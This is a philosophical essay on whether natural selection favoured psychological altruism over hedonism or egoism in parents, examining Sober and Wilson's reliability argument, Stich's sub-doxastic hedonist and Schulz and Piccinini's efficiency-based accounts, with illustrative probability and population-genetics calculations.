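He answers that it might not be fragile. Philosophers describe ordinary beliefs as inferentially integrated, which means roughly that almost any other belief can help to produce or remove them. Someone who believes that her keys are in the kitchen may change her mind because she remembers driving home or notices that her coat is missing.

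Other states represent the world and guide inference but are much harder to change, and people usually can't discover them by introspection. Stich has called these sub-doxastic states since 1978. The best-known examples are the rules of grammar that, according to Noam Chomsky and his followers, people use to speak and understand a language. A speaker can have completely mistaken beliefs about these rules without speaking any differently.

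A second example comes from the psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke. They propose that children have innate "core beliefs" about the physical and mathematical properties of objects. Many people later learn more sophisticated theories that contradict these beliefs, but if Carey and Spelke are right, the core beliefs don't change and still affect how people perform in some experiments.

Now suppose a mother has a sub-doxastic state representing that she will feel bad unless she does what is most helpful for her child. After her child has had colic for three months, she concludes that she would feel better if she stayed in bed. This conclusion has no effect on the sub-doxastic state, which, together with her desire not to feel bad, keeps producing a desire to help.

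This mother has the unalterable illusion that Sober and Wilson thought a disappointed hedonist would need. Stich thinks selection could well have produced it, because a representation can increase fitness without being strictly true. Selection seems to have protected representations from revision in several other areas, and the same solution often evolves more than once.

He argues that the desire to help would be as secure in this hedonist as in an altruist, so selection could not have favoured the altruist for having a more secure desire. He concludes that Sober and Wilson's analysis provides no evidence for psychological altruism, though he doesn't claim that parents really are hedonists of this kind.

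The proposal is coherent but has little direct support. Rules of grammar help people speak, and core beliefs help them reason about objects, but in neither case does a sub-doxastic state keep a desire in place. Stich argues only that such a state could play a belief's role in practical reasoning, because practical reasoning is enough like inference.

A fixed state also wouldn't stop the hedonist from learning new ways to feel better. Suppose she discovers that two glasses of whisky remove her guilt. She still has the sub-doxastic state, but she also has an ordinary belief that drinking will make her feel fine. If that belief can influence her decision, her child is in danger again. To prevent this, selection would have to make her ignore every other source of relief whenever her child needed her. An altruist can learn the same fact about whisky and keep her reason to help, since that reason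 was never to avoid guilt.

### Is the desire still instrumental?

The reply also assumes that a desire sustained by a sub-doxastic state is instrumental. If such a desire were ultimate, the mother with the colicky baby would be an altruist, and the reply would not threaten Sober and Wilson's argument. Stich thinks it is natural to call the desire instrumental, since the mother has it only because she thinks that satisfying it will satisfy another desire.

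But it's not clear that she does think so. If we asked her whether getting up would make her feel better, she would sincerely say no. The only state in her mind that represents otherwise is one she can't detect, and she would reject its content if someone described it to her.

Stich (2016) complicates the matter in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*. He describes Tom, a teenager who wants to go for a long, strenuous run every day because he believes it will get him into the US Olympic track team. Tom eventually realises that he will never be fast enough, but he still wants to run every day, even though he doesn't believe that running is a good means to anything else he wants. His instrumental desire has become an ultimate one.

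Stich rejects the possible objection that a desire first produced by practical reasoning must always count as instrumental. He thinks both sides in the dispute would call a desire for someone's well-being ultimate if the person doesn't currently believe that satisfying it will lead to the satisfaction of any other desire.

The mother with the colicky baby seems to count as an altruist under the 2016 test, since she wants her baby to be well and has no ordinary belief that this will get her anything else she wants. The earlier paper, however, classifies her as a hedonist. The two can be reconciled if "believe" in the test also covers sub-doxastic states, but that reading is strained because these states were meant to differ from ordinary beliefs.

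It may be better to ask what sustains the desire. Tom would still want to run if he stopped caring about the Olympics. But if the mother stopped caring how she felt, the sub-doxastic state would have no desire to combine with, and her desire to help would presumably fade.

This test fits the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, under which a desire is instrumental if practical reasoning produces or sustains it. It also fits the history of the dispute, because egoists have always accepted that people can be wrong about their own motives. On balance, Stich seems justified in calling this mother a hedonist, even though she would deny it.

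The hedonist can appeal to a sub-doxastic state only if that state takes part in the parent's reasoning. Suppose that noticing a child's need always triggered a desire to help, whatever the parent wanted for herself. Even if some part of her brain also represented that she would feel bad if she didn't help, her desire for pleasure would play no role in producing the help, so her desire to help would be ultimate. The hedonist needs a state that evidence can't remove but that leads her to help only through her desire for pleasure. Such a state is possible, but nobody has shown that parents have one.

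### Evidence for altruism, or a way to test for it

Even if such a hedonist is possible, the argument about lost beliefs can still provide evidence for altruism. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that someone thinks human parents are equally likely to be pluralists, hedonists with ordinary beliefs about their feelings, or hedonists with a sub-doxastic state. She then learns that pluralists and sub-doxastic hedonists are each three times as likely as ordinary hedonists to result from selection for dependable care. She should become more confident that parents are pluralists.

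The three probabilities should now be in the ratio 3:1:3. Her confidence in pluralism rises from 33 per cent to about 43 per cent, and her confidence in hedonism of either kind falls from 67 per cent to about 57 per cent. The argument hasn't helped her choose between pluralism and sub-doxastic hedonism, but it has given her some evidence against hedonism by making one version of it less likely. The effect would have been larger if she had initially found the sub-doxastic version far-fetched, and there would have been no effect if she had already ruled out ordinary hedonism.

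An evolutionary argument can be useful without being strong evidence. It might provide little evidence today, because nobody knows how much of a burden a second motive is or how easily parents lose their beliefs, but still help researchers decide which of these facts to look for. Schulz concludes that the objections give us no reason to deny that evolutionary theory has advanced the debate.

Two years later, Schulz (2013) wrote in *Altruism, Egoism, or Neither?* of an "argumentative impasse", which arises because egoistic minds can evolve to behave like altruistic ones.

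Sesardic had raised a more basic doubt in his review of Sober and Wilson's book. He found the argument original and interesting but called it "largely a speculation", and said that they acknowledge this. It describes parents in terms of beliefs and desires, but the physiology behind these is mostly unknown. He expected new evidence to force people to revise many judgements about which mechanisms are reliable and which were available to our ancestors.

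His doubt matters especially for the claim that pluralism was available. Mutations affect how brains develop, so a change that seems small in terms of beliefs and desires, such as going from wanting a child to be well as a means to wanting it for its own sake, might require a great deal of rewiring. It might also require very little, and we can't tell which from Sober and Wilson's argument.

Sesardic was also surprised that they relied on this argument after criticizing Batson's experiments on empathy and helping so harshly. Sober told him that some of the egoistic explanations Batson had ruled out were never very plausible. Sesardic thought this was a fair point, but said that other explanations deserved to be taken seriously and that nobody could have known in advance how the experiments would turn out.

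Sober and Wilson set Batson's results aside because an egoist can always suppose that the helper got some hidden psychological benefit. But an egoist can just as easily suppose that the helper is a sub-doxastic hedonist, with a hidden belief that no evidence can change. If the mere possibility of such an explanation defeats the experiments, it should defeat the evolutionary argument too. It seems more reasonable to say that both provide some evidence and neither is conclusive.

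Lemos (2004), in *Psychological hedonism, evolutionary biology, and the experience machine*, also concluded that the evolutionary argument was not strong enough in its existing form. He still rejected hedonism, because of a thought experiment by Robert Nozick. In it, a machine could give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, while you floated in a tank believing they were real. Many people say they would refuse to be connected, which suggests they want something besides pleasant experiences.

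A hedonist can reply that people who refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine do so because they find the idea of it unpleasant. Sober and Wilson did not think Nozick's argument refutes hedonism, and Lemos defends the argument against their objections. Even if Lemos is right, refuting hedonism does not establish altruism. Someone might refuse the machine because she wants to climb real mountains, and that desire has nothing to do with anyone else's welfare. A parent who refused because her children would be left alone would be a better example of altruism.

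Stich and Schulz have since helped write the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on altruism. Its notes mention Sober and Wilson's argument, the critique and the response, but contain no verdict on who was right. The entry ends with credit to Batson's experiments for moving the debate forward.

### What each consideration is worth

The possibility of a parent believing their child needs help without feeling distress is weak evidence for altruism. Beliefs and feelings are often imperfectly linked in evolved minds, and a future-pain hedonist doesn't need to feel distress at the time to act. The possibility does suggest investigating whether parents with unusually blunted feelings look after their children less dependably. If they do just as well, present-pain hedonism would be hard to defend.

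The argument from the need for strong distress is even weaker, because Machery's objection applies to altruists in almost the same way. It is also hard to test, since nobody knows how to measure how difficult it is for selection to adjust the strength of a feeling or desire.

Because a backup is useful, we have reason to expect parents to have more than one mechanism that leads them to help their children, provided the extra mechanism requires few resources. This supports altruism only if an ultimate desire for the child's welfare keeps working when every hedonistic mechanism fails. To find out, one would need to study whether parents who have become indifferent to their own pleasure and pain still want their children to be well.

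The danger of losing a belief is the best of the four considerations. It provides real evidence against hedonism that relies on ordinary beliefs about feelings, but not against hedonism that relies on a suitable sub-doxastic state. It also suggests a fairly clear test. If parents become convinced that looking after their children doesn't make them feel better and that they wouldn't feel guilty if they stopped, ordinary hedonists should gradually lose the desire to do it. Altruists should keep the desire, and so should sub-doxastic hedonists as long as they still care how they feel.

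## Can natural selection tell apart two motives that lead to the same behaviour?

If two motives lead parents to give the same care, and both require the same resources to develop and maintain, selection favours neither. Biologists call a difference like this selectively neutral.

Neutral traits still spread or disappear by luck, since some parents happen to have more children than others. In the simplest models, a neutral trait's chance of eventually taking over a population equals its starting share. If one parent in 1,000 were an altruist and the rest were hedonists, altruism would have a 0.1 per cent chance of taking over. Hedonism would have the same chance if the numbers were reversed, so the outcome would depend mostly on which motive was there first.

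Luck also largely determines which motive spreads when the two have almost equal effects on reproduction. In a population of 1,000, a reproductive advantage of one part in 10,000 raises the chance that a motive new to one individual spreads to the whole population only from 0.10 to 0.11 per cent. An advantage of 1 per cent raises it to about 2 per cent.

Natural selection may favour neither of two motives even when they lead to different behaviour. Suppose a hedonistic mother sometimes fails her child because she feels strangely calm, while an altruistic mother sometimes fails hers because she is so hungry that she puts her own needs first. If these failures are equally common and equally dangerous, the two mothers are equally fit and selection favours neither, even though a psychologist who watched them closely could tell them apart.

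Natural selection can therefore favour one motive over the other only if the difference in behaviour changed how many children our ancestors raised. A difference that appears only in situations they never met could not have had this effect.

### An egoist who follows the altruist's rule

Brunero argues that Sober and Wilson's own objection to the experiments on helping prevents them from finding such a difference. Experimenters can show fairly easily that people don't always help for money, power or reputation, because people sometimes give these up to help. Internal rewards, such as a warm feeling or relief from guilt, are much harder to rule out. For example, Sober and Wilson suggested that the people in Batson's experiments who helped when they could have walked away might have wanted to avoid feeling guilty afterwards.

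Brunero imagines a parent who follows exactly the same rule as Sober and Wilson's altruist, but only because doing so lets her avoid guilt and enjoy warm feelings. He labels her motive EGO-ALT. Because both parents do the same things, he concludes that the two motives were equally likely to evolve.

That conclusion also requires that the two motives use the same amount of resources and were equally available to our ancestors. Brunero doesn't discuss either condition. But Sober and Wilson don't claim that altruism uses fewer resources, so this gap in his argument doesn't help them much.

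It is less clear that EGO-ALT would produce the same behaviour. If the parent's desire to help depends on internal rewards, she should lose it when the rewards stop, as Sober and Wilson's hedonist does after too many nights with a colicky baby. If she would keep the desire without the rewards, it's hard to see why we should call her an egoist. Brunero says her egoistic desire "need not impact" the desire that guides her behaviour, which makes her a dependable parent but also makes her look like an altruist.

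Stich's later proposal fills in the details better. His sub-doxastic hedonist still helps only because she wants pleasure, but her desire to help doesn't disappear after several bad nights.

Brunero expects Sober and Wilson to reply that an egoist and an altruist would behave differently as parents. He answers that psychologists could then observe the difference, perhaps in an experiment, and work out the motives from it. So selection can favour altruism over egoism only if the two lead to different behaviour, and in that case we could identify the motives without evolutionary theory.

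### Why trust the argument and not the experiments?

Others had already complained that Sober and Wilson were applying a double standard. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, had claimed that empathy produces altruistic motives, and *Unto Others* called the evidence inconclusive. In his commentary on the book (2000), Batson welcomed its discussion of the two senses of altruism but thought the book did his experiments a disservice. He said that Sober and Wilson offered only egoistic explanations that researchers had already ruled out, and that he knew of no plausible one remaining. Unless they could supply a plausible one, he wrote, they should correct their verdict.

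In the same journal symposium, Harman (2000) raised a more general problem in *Can evolutionary theory provide evidence against psychological hedonism?* Sober and Wilson claim that no psychological evidence gives us grounds for rejecting hedonism, but they defend this claim one case at a time. Harman argues that they need a general procedure for turning any account of someone's motives into a hedonistic one. For example, given any account on which Ann wants Bill to do well, one could add that she wants this only because she would otherwise feel bad. But the same procedure would turn an account of an altruistic parent into an account of a hedonistic one, so the evolutionary argument becomes weaker the better the procedure works.

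Rosas (2002) concluded in *Psychological and Evolutionary Evidence for Altruism* that the reasoning behind the experiments and the reasoning behind the reliability argument rely on the same folk-psychological "laws", everyday generalisations about how people's beliefs and desires lead them to act. In his view, Sober and Wilson accepted one and rejected the other only because they were confused.

The cases described so far support his view. We ordinarily assume that someone who wants a thing only as a means will stop pursuing it when she finds an easier way to get what she really wants. Batson relies on this assumption when he treats people who could easily leave, but stay and help, as wanting more than relief from their own distress. The same assumption underlies the reliability argument's prediction that a hedonist will stop getting up for her baby once she learns that earplugs make her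 feel better. In both cases, an egoist can reply that the person expects to feel guilty if she doesn't help.

Batson uses the assumption to infer people's motives from how they behaved, while Sober and Wilson use it to predict how parents with different possible motives would have behaved. This doesn't make Sober and Wilson's argument safer, because they need the assumption to be true of ancestors whom nobody can observe, while Batson needs it only for the people in his laboratory.

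Rosas objects to how Sober and Wilson treated the evidence, not to the idea that altruistic motives could have evolved. In *Beyond the Sociobiological Dilemma*, he says that sociobiologists have overlooked the possibility that psychological altruism evolved because it benefits the altruist's own reproduction.

In *Morality and 'Unto Others'*, Sober and Wilson (2000) responded to commentators in the same symposium, discussing Batson's experiments and whether anyone can find out what people's ultimate motives are. Their book had already argued for looking at evolution because one motive may have been more likely to evolve than another, even if both can produce the same kind of behaviour.

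This is true, but it answers the critics only if the two motives lead to different behaviour in other situations that mattered to selection. Sober and Wilson can say that they do. Fear of guilt might explain why someone helps a stranger for an afternoon, but a parent who helps only from fear of guilt has years to discover that the guilt is milder than she expected. A hedonist could therefore do everything that Batson's subjects did and still be a less dependable parent than an altruist. If so, Sober and Wilson can consistently say both that the experiments are inconclusive and that selection favoured altruism.

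The difference might also be too small for a study to detect easily. Suppose altruists meet 91 per cent of their children's urgent needs and hedonists meet 90 per cent. If researchers observed each parent once, they would need about 13,500 parents of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. But if each child has ten urgent needs while growing up, and one failure in ten is fatal, the altruists' children are about 1 per cent more likely to survive. If altruists started as one parent in a hundred, they would make up half the population after about 455 generations, or roughly 11,000 years.

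This reply answers Harman and weakens one side of Brunero's dilemma, since a difference that matters to selection may be impractical to observe. But Brunero is right that psychologists could observe it in principle. They can also create situations that our ancestors rarely met, by misleading people about the effects of helping or offering them an easy escape. In a passage that Sesardic quotes, Sober and Wilson wrote that the conflict "seems unresolvable" without an evolutionary perspective. That claim is too strong if their own argument predicts a difference in behaviour.

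### Does it matter that helping feels good?

Brunero also doubts that internal rewards threaten altruism at all. Sober and Wilson had defended the relevance of these rewards with the example of a heroin addict who can get heroin only by helping people. He helps a great deal, but nobody would call him an altruist. Sober and Wilson argue that someone "hooked" on the pleasure of helping is no different.

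Brunero illustrates what he thinks is an important difference with two people who want their fathers to be healthy. Alice wants this because she believes it will make her mother happy. Her mother's happiness comes from the father's health, not from Alice's desire for it. Barry gets a warm feeling from the desire itself, and he needn't have any belief about that effect.

Like Alice, the addict helps people because he believes it will get him something else. Barry's warm feeling, by contrast, is an effect of his desire, but that doesn't mean he has the desire for the sake of the feeling.

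An egoist could reply that Barry also has a desire about his own desires, such as wanting his concern for his father to be a means to feeling good. Brunero objects that Sober and Wilson classify desires by whom they are about, so any desire about one's own desires counts as self-directed, even the desire that one's concern for others be ultimate. The egoist would then win by definition, and no experiment or evolutionary argument could be relevant.

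Brunero illustrates the problem with a case from the philosopher C. D. Broad, in which a doctor goes abroad to treat the sick, knowing that his life would be more pleasant at home. An egoist may say that the doctor wants to help only because wanting to help is rewarding. If this means that the desire has pleasant effects, it leaves open what the doctor ultimately wants. If it means that he wants the desire for the sake of those effects, Brunero says, the egoist has ruled out altruism by definition.

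The first part of this argument is convincing. A mother who loves her daughter may be happier for it, but it doesn't follow that she wants her daughter to be well for the sake of her own happiness.

The second part depends on how we classify desires. May classifies them by who has to benefit for the desire to come true, so a desire about one's own mind need not be egoistic. Wanting one's concern for others to make one feel good would still be egoistic, but the egoist would need psychological evidence that everyone secretly wants this.

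Brunero also overlooks a way for the egoist to avoid both problems. Stich's hedonist needs no desire about her desires, because her behaviour is guided by a hidden state representing that helping will spare her pain. Many parents surely do expect to feel terrible if they neglect their children, and this could move them just as the prospect of heroin moves the addict. Brunero has shown that we can't infer egoism from the fact that helping feels good, but this doesn't rule out that some people help in order to feel good.

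### How much should selection change our minds?

Suppose someone first thinks that human parents are equally likely to be pluralists or hedonists. She then learns that selection favoured dependable parents, and judges that this makes pluralism 1.5 times as probable as hedonism. Her confidence in pluralism rises from 50 per cent to 1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 1), or 60 per cent.

In general, she should multiply her starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if pluralism is true divided by its probability if hedonism is true. The ratio in this example is 1.5. A person who started with a different opinion would end with a different one, even if she accepted the same ratio:

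| Initial confidence in pluralism | After a ratio of 1 | After a ratio of 1.5 | After a ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 20 per cent | 27 per cent | 43 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 60 per cent | 75 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 80 per cent | 86 per cent | 92 per cent |

If a hedonist could be just as reliable using the same resources, and was just as likely to arise, the ratio would be 1 and nobody should change her confidence. Someone who starts with even odds, and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that hedonists can match pluralists in this way and that the ratio is otherwise 1.5, should raise her confidence only to 55 per cent.

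The ratio is hard to estimate because it depends on more than which motive makes for better parents. In *Response to Buller*, Hagen accepts a critic's point that some evolutionary psychologists, including prominent ones, have drawn mistaken conclusions about people's motives from evolutionary explanations of their behaviour. Sober and Wilson avoid the crudest such mistake, which would be to infer that parents want to spread their genes from the fact that caring for children spreads them. But a motive that would make for better parents can still fail to evolve, just as a second heart can, even if it would be useful.

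#### Missing variation

Suppose our ancestors were hedonists, and a mutation that made a parent a pluralist gave her a 1 per cent advantage. In a population of 1,000, each such mutation would have about a 2 per cent chance of spreading to everyone. The other 98 per cent would be lost, mostly because the first few carriers happened to leave no surviving children.

If the mutation occurred ten times, the chance that pluralism would take over at least once would be about 18 per cent. The chance would reach 50 per cent after about 35 occurrences and 86 per cent after 100. A larger advantage would make takeover much more likely. The altruists in the earlier illustration, whose children survived about 9 per cent more often than the hedonists' children, would have about a one in six chance of taking over each time the mutation occurred.

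So even if Sober and Wilson are right that only a small change separates a hedonist from a pluralist, how often that change happened may also matter, and nobody knows how often it did.

#### Ancestry

The last calculation assumes that our ancestors started as hedonists, but they may not have. Animals looked after their young long before they could think about how they would feel tomorrow. If some of these animals already had a motive aimed directly at the welfare of their young, hedonism would have had to replace it, and would have had little chance of doing so if hedonists were only as good at parenting as altruists.

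If the two motives were equally reliable, whichever came second would therefore be less likely to evolve. Stich's hedonist threatens Sober and Wilson's argument if our ancestors began with hedonism and had no reason to change, but much less so if they began with something closer to altruism. The history of parental motives could move the likelihood ratio in either direction, even if we knew exactly how reliable each motive was.

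#### By-products

Some traits exist only because they are by-products of something useful. Blood is red because of the haemoglobin that carries oxygen, and the colour needn't have helped anyone survive. A motive could also be a by-product. Selection might have favoured a general ability to learn from pleasure and pain because it helped animals find food and avoid injury. If that ability also made them adequate parents, they might have remained hedonists even though an altruistic desire would have served them better.

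Altruism could also be a by-product. The teenager who kept wanting to run after giving up on the Olympics had first wanted to run as a means to an end, then came to want it for its own sake. A parent might come to want her child's welfare in the same way, even if selection never favoured a separate altruistic desire. Stich argues in the same paper that even if psychological altruism exists in some or all human groups, there may be no purely evolutionary explanation for it. If he is right, people could be altruists even if Sober and Wilson's argument fails.

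#### Past environments

A motive that works badly now may have worked well when it evolved. According to the textbook chapter *Evolutionary Psychology*, evolutionary psychologists believed that they could use evolutionary theory to work out what problems the mind had to solve, given enough information about how our ancestors lived. The reliability argument depends on unusually detailed information about how often ancestral parents failed to feel distress when their children were in trouble, and how often those failures led to a death.

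In the earlier illustration, a parent who noticed her child's need felt distress 90 per cent of the time, and the altruist met 8.6 percentage points more needs than the hedonist. If distress had followed 99 per cent of the time, with all else equal, the gap would have been only 0.9 points. That gap would have mattered even less if grandparents or neighbours usually helped when a parent didn't.

We can't learn from bones and stone tools how often a mother felt calm while her child was in danger. Studies of living parents could provide a rough figure, but it would be a good estimate for the past only if the link between noticing a child's trouble and feeling distress has stayed much the same.

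## When is wanting another's good cheaper than working out one's own advantage?

An egoist and an altruist who help equally often may still differ in how much effort they need to decide. Sober and Wilson discussed efficiency in terms of the energy needed to have a desire. Reasoning from a desire also takes time and attention, and an egoist may have to reason more.

### What an egoist has to work out

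Suppose a hungry stranger arrives at a camp where a woman has just cooked a meal. If she is an egoist, she has to work out what she would gain by sharing it, including whether the stranger will come back next season with food of his own, and whether the neighbours are watching and reward generosity. If she simply wants hungry people to eat, she only needs to know that he is hungry and that there is enough food.

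In 2016, Schulz based an evolutionary argument on this difference. He claimed that non-egoists often need less time, concentration and attention to work out how to help, so selection often favours a move away from purely egoistic helping. In *Applications of the Account of the Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, a blog post about his 2018 book *Efficient Cognition*, he compares altruism to a specialised rule for decisions about helping certain others. An egoist instead applies one general rule, to further her own interests, to every decision.

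A specialised rule is quick because it ignores most of the circumstances, and it fails when those circumstances matter. Some made-up numbers can show when each kind of agent does better. Let *r* be the proportion of occasions on which helping raises the helper's reproductive success, *B* the gain on those occasions and *L* the loss on the others. The altruist always helps. The egoist spends *c* on each decision and judges correctly with probability *a*. The altruist does better exactly when

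*c* + *r*(1 − *a*)*B* > (1 − *r*)*aL*

The left side is what the egoist loses by deliberating and by wrongly refusing to help. The right side is what the altruist loses by helping when an egoist would rightly have refused. If *B* is 10, *L* is 5, *a* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.2, the altruist does better when helping is advantageous on more than about 78 per cent of occasions. If the egoist never made a mistake, that threshold would rise to 96 per cent.

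With these numbers, most of the altruist's advantage comes from the egoist's mistakes rather than the effort the egoist spends deciding. Schulz presents efficiency as an addition to the usual debate about reliability, but the two are hard to separate. If a parent spends ten seconds working out whether a drowning child is worth saving, she wastes effort, and the delay may also let the child drown.

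### A belief that never changes

Helping one's own child in serious trouble is nearly always advantageous, so an altruist should do well in this case, but an egoist also has the least to work out here. Stich's sub-doxastic hedonist doesn't weigh up neighbours and future favours, because the state that links helping to her own feelings never changes.

Schulz argued in 2013 that selection would not preserve a "sticky" belief like this for long. His reason comes from a general theory of why animals have beliefs and desires, which he sets out in *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making*. An animal that runs on reflexes needs a separate link to hiding from each sight, sound and smell of a predator. An animal that can represent "predator" needs only one link, from that representation to hiding, so it has less to change if hiding stops working. An animal that also represents its goals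 can compute a response without storing one for each situation. Deciding with representations is slower and takes more attention, but Schulz thinks it is still worthwhile when the right response depends on many cues, is fairly easy to compute and changes often. *The adaptive importance of cognitive efficiency* (2010) had already proposed that beliefs and desires evolved because they let organisms do the same things more efficiently, not because they made new kinds of behaviour possible.

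The sticky belief brings none of these benefits. Every time her child needs her, the hedonistic mother makes an inference that always ends with a desire to help. Selection could remove the belief and let the child's need produce the desire directly, which would make her an altruist. Or it could remove the desire as well and leave a reflex. Schulz concludes that either way, the sticky hedonist is only a "temporary stepping stone".

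This reply to Stich is a good one because it works even if his hedonist is a perfectly dependable parent. But wanting her child's good for its own sake may save her very little effort. Egoism takes effort when it requires deliberating about many uncertain things, and the sticky hedonist doesn't do that. She takes one fixed step outside awareness, which presumably needs no concentration. If that step makes almost no difference to her reproductive success, luck will largely determine whether it survives. Egoists who do have to deliberate gain flexibility in return.

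Nobody has measured how much cognitive effort an organism saves by wanting another's good instead of working out its own advantage. According to a review of Schulz's *Efficient Cognition* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he never explains how to measure cognitive efficiency. He counts it as a gain when an organism needs eight behavioural dispositions instead of 16. But a reflexive organism doesn't consider its dispositions before acting, so it is unclear how to compare the energy its reflexes use with the effort of thinking. The problem is less serious for altruists and hedonists, since both have beliefs and desires. One could at least compare how long they take to decide.

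Schulz also accepts that selection against egoism need not produce altruists. It could produce "behaviorist" helpers, whose helping is geared to reciprocation, or reflex-driven helpers, who are neither altruists nor egoists. A reflex seems unlikely to be enough for human parents, since a feverish child and a hungry one need different things.

### Two ways of coming to want another's good

Schulz developed these ideas with another philosopher, Gualtiero Piccinini. *The Ways of Altruism* (Piccinini and Schulz 2018) begins with the "helper's decision problem" of when to help. Whether helping is adaptive depends on how closely the two organisms are related, how likely the other is to return the favour, whether anyone punishes those who refuse, and other factors. No animal can weigh all these factors exactly, so selection can only produce rules of thumb that work well enough most of the time.

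They don't assume that egoism is the default explanation of helping. Bacteria and insects responded automatically long before any animal had desires, so if there is a default, it is automatic behaviour. A cow that releases milk by reflex is neither an egoist nor an altruist, because no desire is involved. But a person who feels an urge to soothe a crying baby has a desire in their broad sense of the word, even if she doesn't deliberate or picture a particular outcome.

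Philosophers usually classify desires by their content, meaning whose good they are for. Piccinini and Schulz also classify them by the mechanism that produces them. A mechanism is egoistic if selection favoured it only because it increased its bearer's own reproductive success. It is altruistic if selection favoured it at least partly because it increased the reproductive success of others. They use these two distinctions to define four kinds of motivation:

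- Psychological egoists help when they conclude that helping will serve their own good.
- Classical altruists have ultimate desires for the good of others, and these desires do not come from an egoistic mechanism. The main source is an evolved disposition, such as one that produces an urge to soothe a baby when it cries.
- Nonclassical altruists also have ultimate desires for the good of others, but an egoistic mechanism produced them. The main source is learning through reward.
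- Impersonal agents act on desires that are for nobody's good. Someone who volunteers to defend her community because she wants adventure is an example.

Soldiers are their example of nonclassical altruism. Training, discipline and combat reward soldiers for looking after one another and punish them for failing to, and many come to care about their comrades. A soldier may then want a comrade to survive for no further reason, much as a father wants his daughter to survive.

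Their companion paper, *The Evolution of Psychological Altruism*, says that the nonclassical kind generates desires to help others "for the sake of the organism providing the help". This could suggest that the soldier is secretly looking after himself. But "for the sake of" refers here to the evolutionary function of the mechanism, not to the soldier's reason for helping. (Whether a desire that reward has shaped can really be altruistic is disputed.)

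Reward can only strengthen a desire that already exists. Piccinini and Schulz doubt that self-interested calculation often produces the initial desire to help, because the would-be helper usually knows too little about what she would gain by helping. They conclude that altruistic desires probably began with evolved dispositions. Stich's example of a teenage runner suggests another possibility, since the runner first wanted to run as a means to an end and still wanted to run when it no longer served that end.

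### When to inherit the desire and when to learn it

According to Piccinini and Schulz, selection favours classical altruism when helping is reliably adaptive from one generation to the next, whatever the social circumstances. The need should also be easy to recognise and possible to meet without much sacrifice, but the help required should vary too much for a reflex to provide it. They think helping needy children fits this description, and perhaps helping sexual partners and injured group members does too.

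Selection favours nonclassical altruism when the value of helping changes between generations but stays much the same within a lifetime. Wolves, vervet monkeys and vampire bats depend on other members of their groups, but members come and go, form alliances against one another, and sometimes take without giving. An animal born with a desire to help every companion would end up feeding freeloaders. If it instead learns to care about the allies who treat it well, it can avoid most freeloaders without calculating its advantage each time it could help.

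Egoism works best when the value of helping changes from case to case and the helper can tell how much it is worth in each, as in a trade with someone who is bound to repay her.

The earlier numbers can be extended to compare all three. Suppose each agent has 100 chances to help in a lifetime. The nonclassical altruist helps on five of the first ten occasions as a trial. She then acquires a lasting desire to help if helping was advantageous on average, and stops helping if it wasn't.

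| When helping pays | Classical altruist | Nonclassical altruist | Egoist |
|---|---|---|---|
| On 95 per cent of occasions in every generation | 925 | 879 | 833 |
| On 95 per cent of occasions in half of the generations and 5 per cent in the rest | 250 | 429 | 405 |
| On half of the occasions in every generation, in no regular order | 250 | 238 | 405 |

The figures are average lifetime payoffs, and each kind of agent comes first in one row. The ranking in the second row is sensitive to the assumptions. If the egoist judged correctly 95 per cent of the time instead of 90, she would average about 443 and overtake the nonclassical altruist. The table also assumes that the learner draws the right lesson, but in reality she learns from what feels rewarding, and that can include spending time with a charming freeloader.

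Parents belong in the first row if their children's serious needs are nearly always worth meeting. Piccinini and Schulz argue that a desire to help needy offspring is virtually universal, since people everywhere find infanticide a difficult decision, even in cultures where it is common. This is some evidence that the desire is widespread, but it doesn't show that the desire is ultimate, because a hedonist who expected to be overcome with grief would also find the decision difficult.

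They also argue that egoists will miss some opportunities that selection would favour. If a woman's sense of her own well-being tracks only her own reproductive success, she won't help her sister's children even when doing so would spread her genes. This argument doesn't count against egoistic parents, though, because looking after one's own children increases one's reproductive success.

### Are parents classical altruists?

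That fact is also a problem for the classification. Piccinini and Schulz treat helping one's offspring as a leading example of classical altruism. But a disposition to look after one's children could spread simply because parents who have it have more surviving offspring. On their definition, a mechanism that selection favoured only for increasing the number of its bearer's own offspring is egoistic. A mother born with a disposition to love her children would then be a nonclassical altruist, like the soldier, even though she never had to learn it.

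Their definition of an altruistic mechanism may answer this, because it includes mechanisms that selection favoured for increasing the reproductive success of others as well as the bearer's. A child who survives can have children of its own, so the mother's care increases the reproductive success of both.

Whether this works depends partly on how biologists count reproductive success. When a mother saves her son's life, one biologist might record an extra surviving child for the mother. Another might record the survival as the son's own success and count the mother's care as help for a relative who shares half of her genes. If applied consistently, both methods predict that the same genes will spread, but the mother's disposition looks egoistic under the first and altruistic under the second.

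The answer may also be too broad. Allies in a group of vampire bats can both gain from caring about each other, so the mechanism that bonds them might count as altruistic too. Piccinini and Schulz regard such bonding as a typical source of nonclassical altruism. They would have to show that selection favoured parental love partly because it benefited the child, but favoured bonding between allies only because it benefited the animal forming the bond. It is hard to see what evidence could show this when both parties gain.

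It seems better to ask whether the desire has to be learned. *The Evolution of Psychological Altruism* comes close to this when it says that classical altruism is adaptive where the desire to help is reliable across generations and so need not be learned. By this test, parents are classical altruists if their desire for their children's welfare is ultimate and largely unlearned. Whether they pass doesn't affect the dispute about egoism, because a parent who wants her child to be well for its own sake is a counterexample to egoism however she acquired that desire.

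### Why want anything besides descendants?

Economists have a similar puzzle about desires. They often describe a person's choices with a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the person chooses the option with the highest expected number. Selection favours those who leave more descendants, so why don't people want only descendants, and treat food and warmth as means to having them?

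A creature like that would want many descendants and would let a sickly child die whenever this made room for two healthy ones, so it would not be a loving parent. A particular child's welfare is an intermediate goal, as food is. Explaining why evolved creatures have intermediate goals could therefore help explain parental love.

Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, considers individuals who choose repeatedly between options without knowing the odds, like a gambler facing several unfamiliar slot machines. He shows that if their utility reflects the rate at which each option produces expected offspring, they can adapt quickly to any odds using a simple rule of thumb, without beliefs about probabilities. Conversely, he proves that anyone whose rule works best whatever the odds must choose as if they had this utility function.

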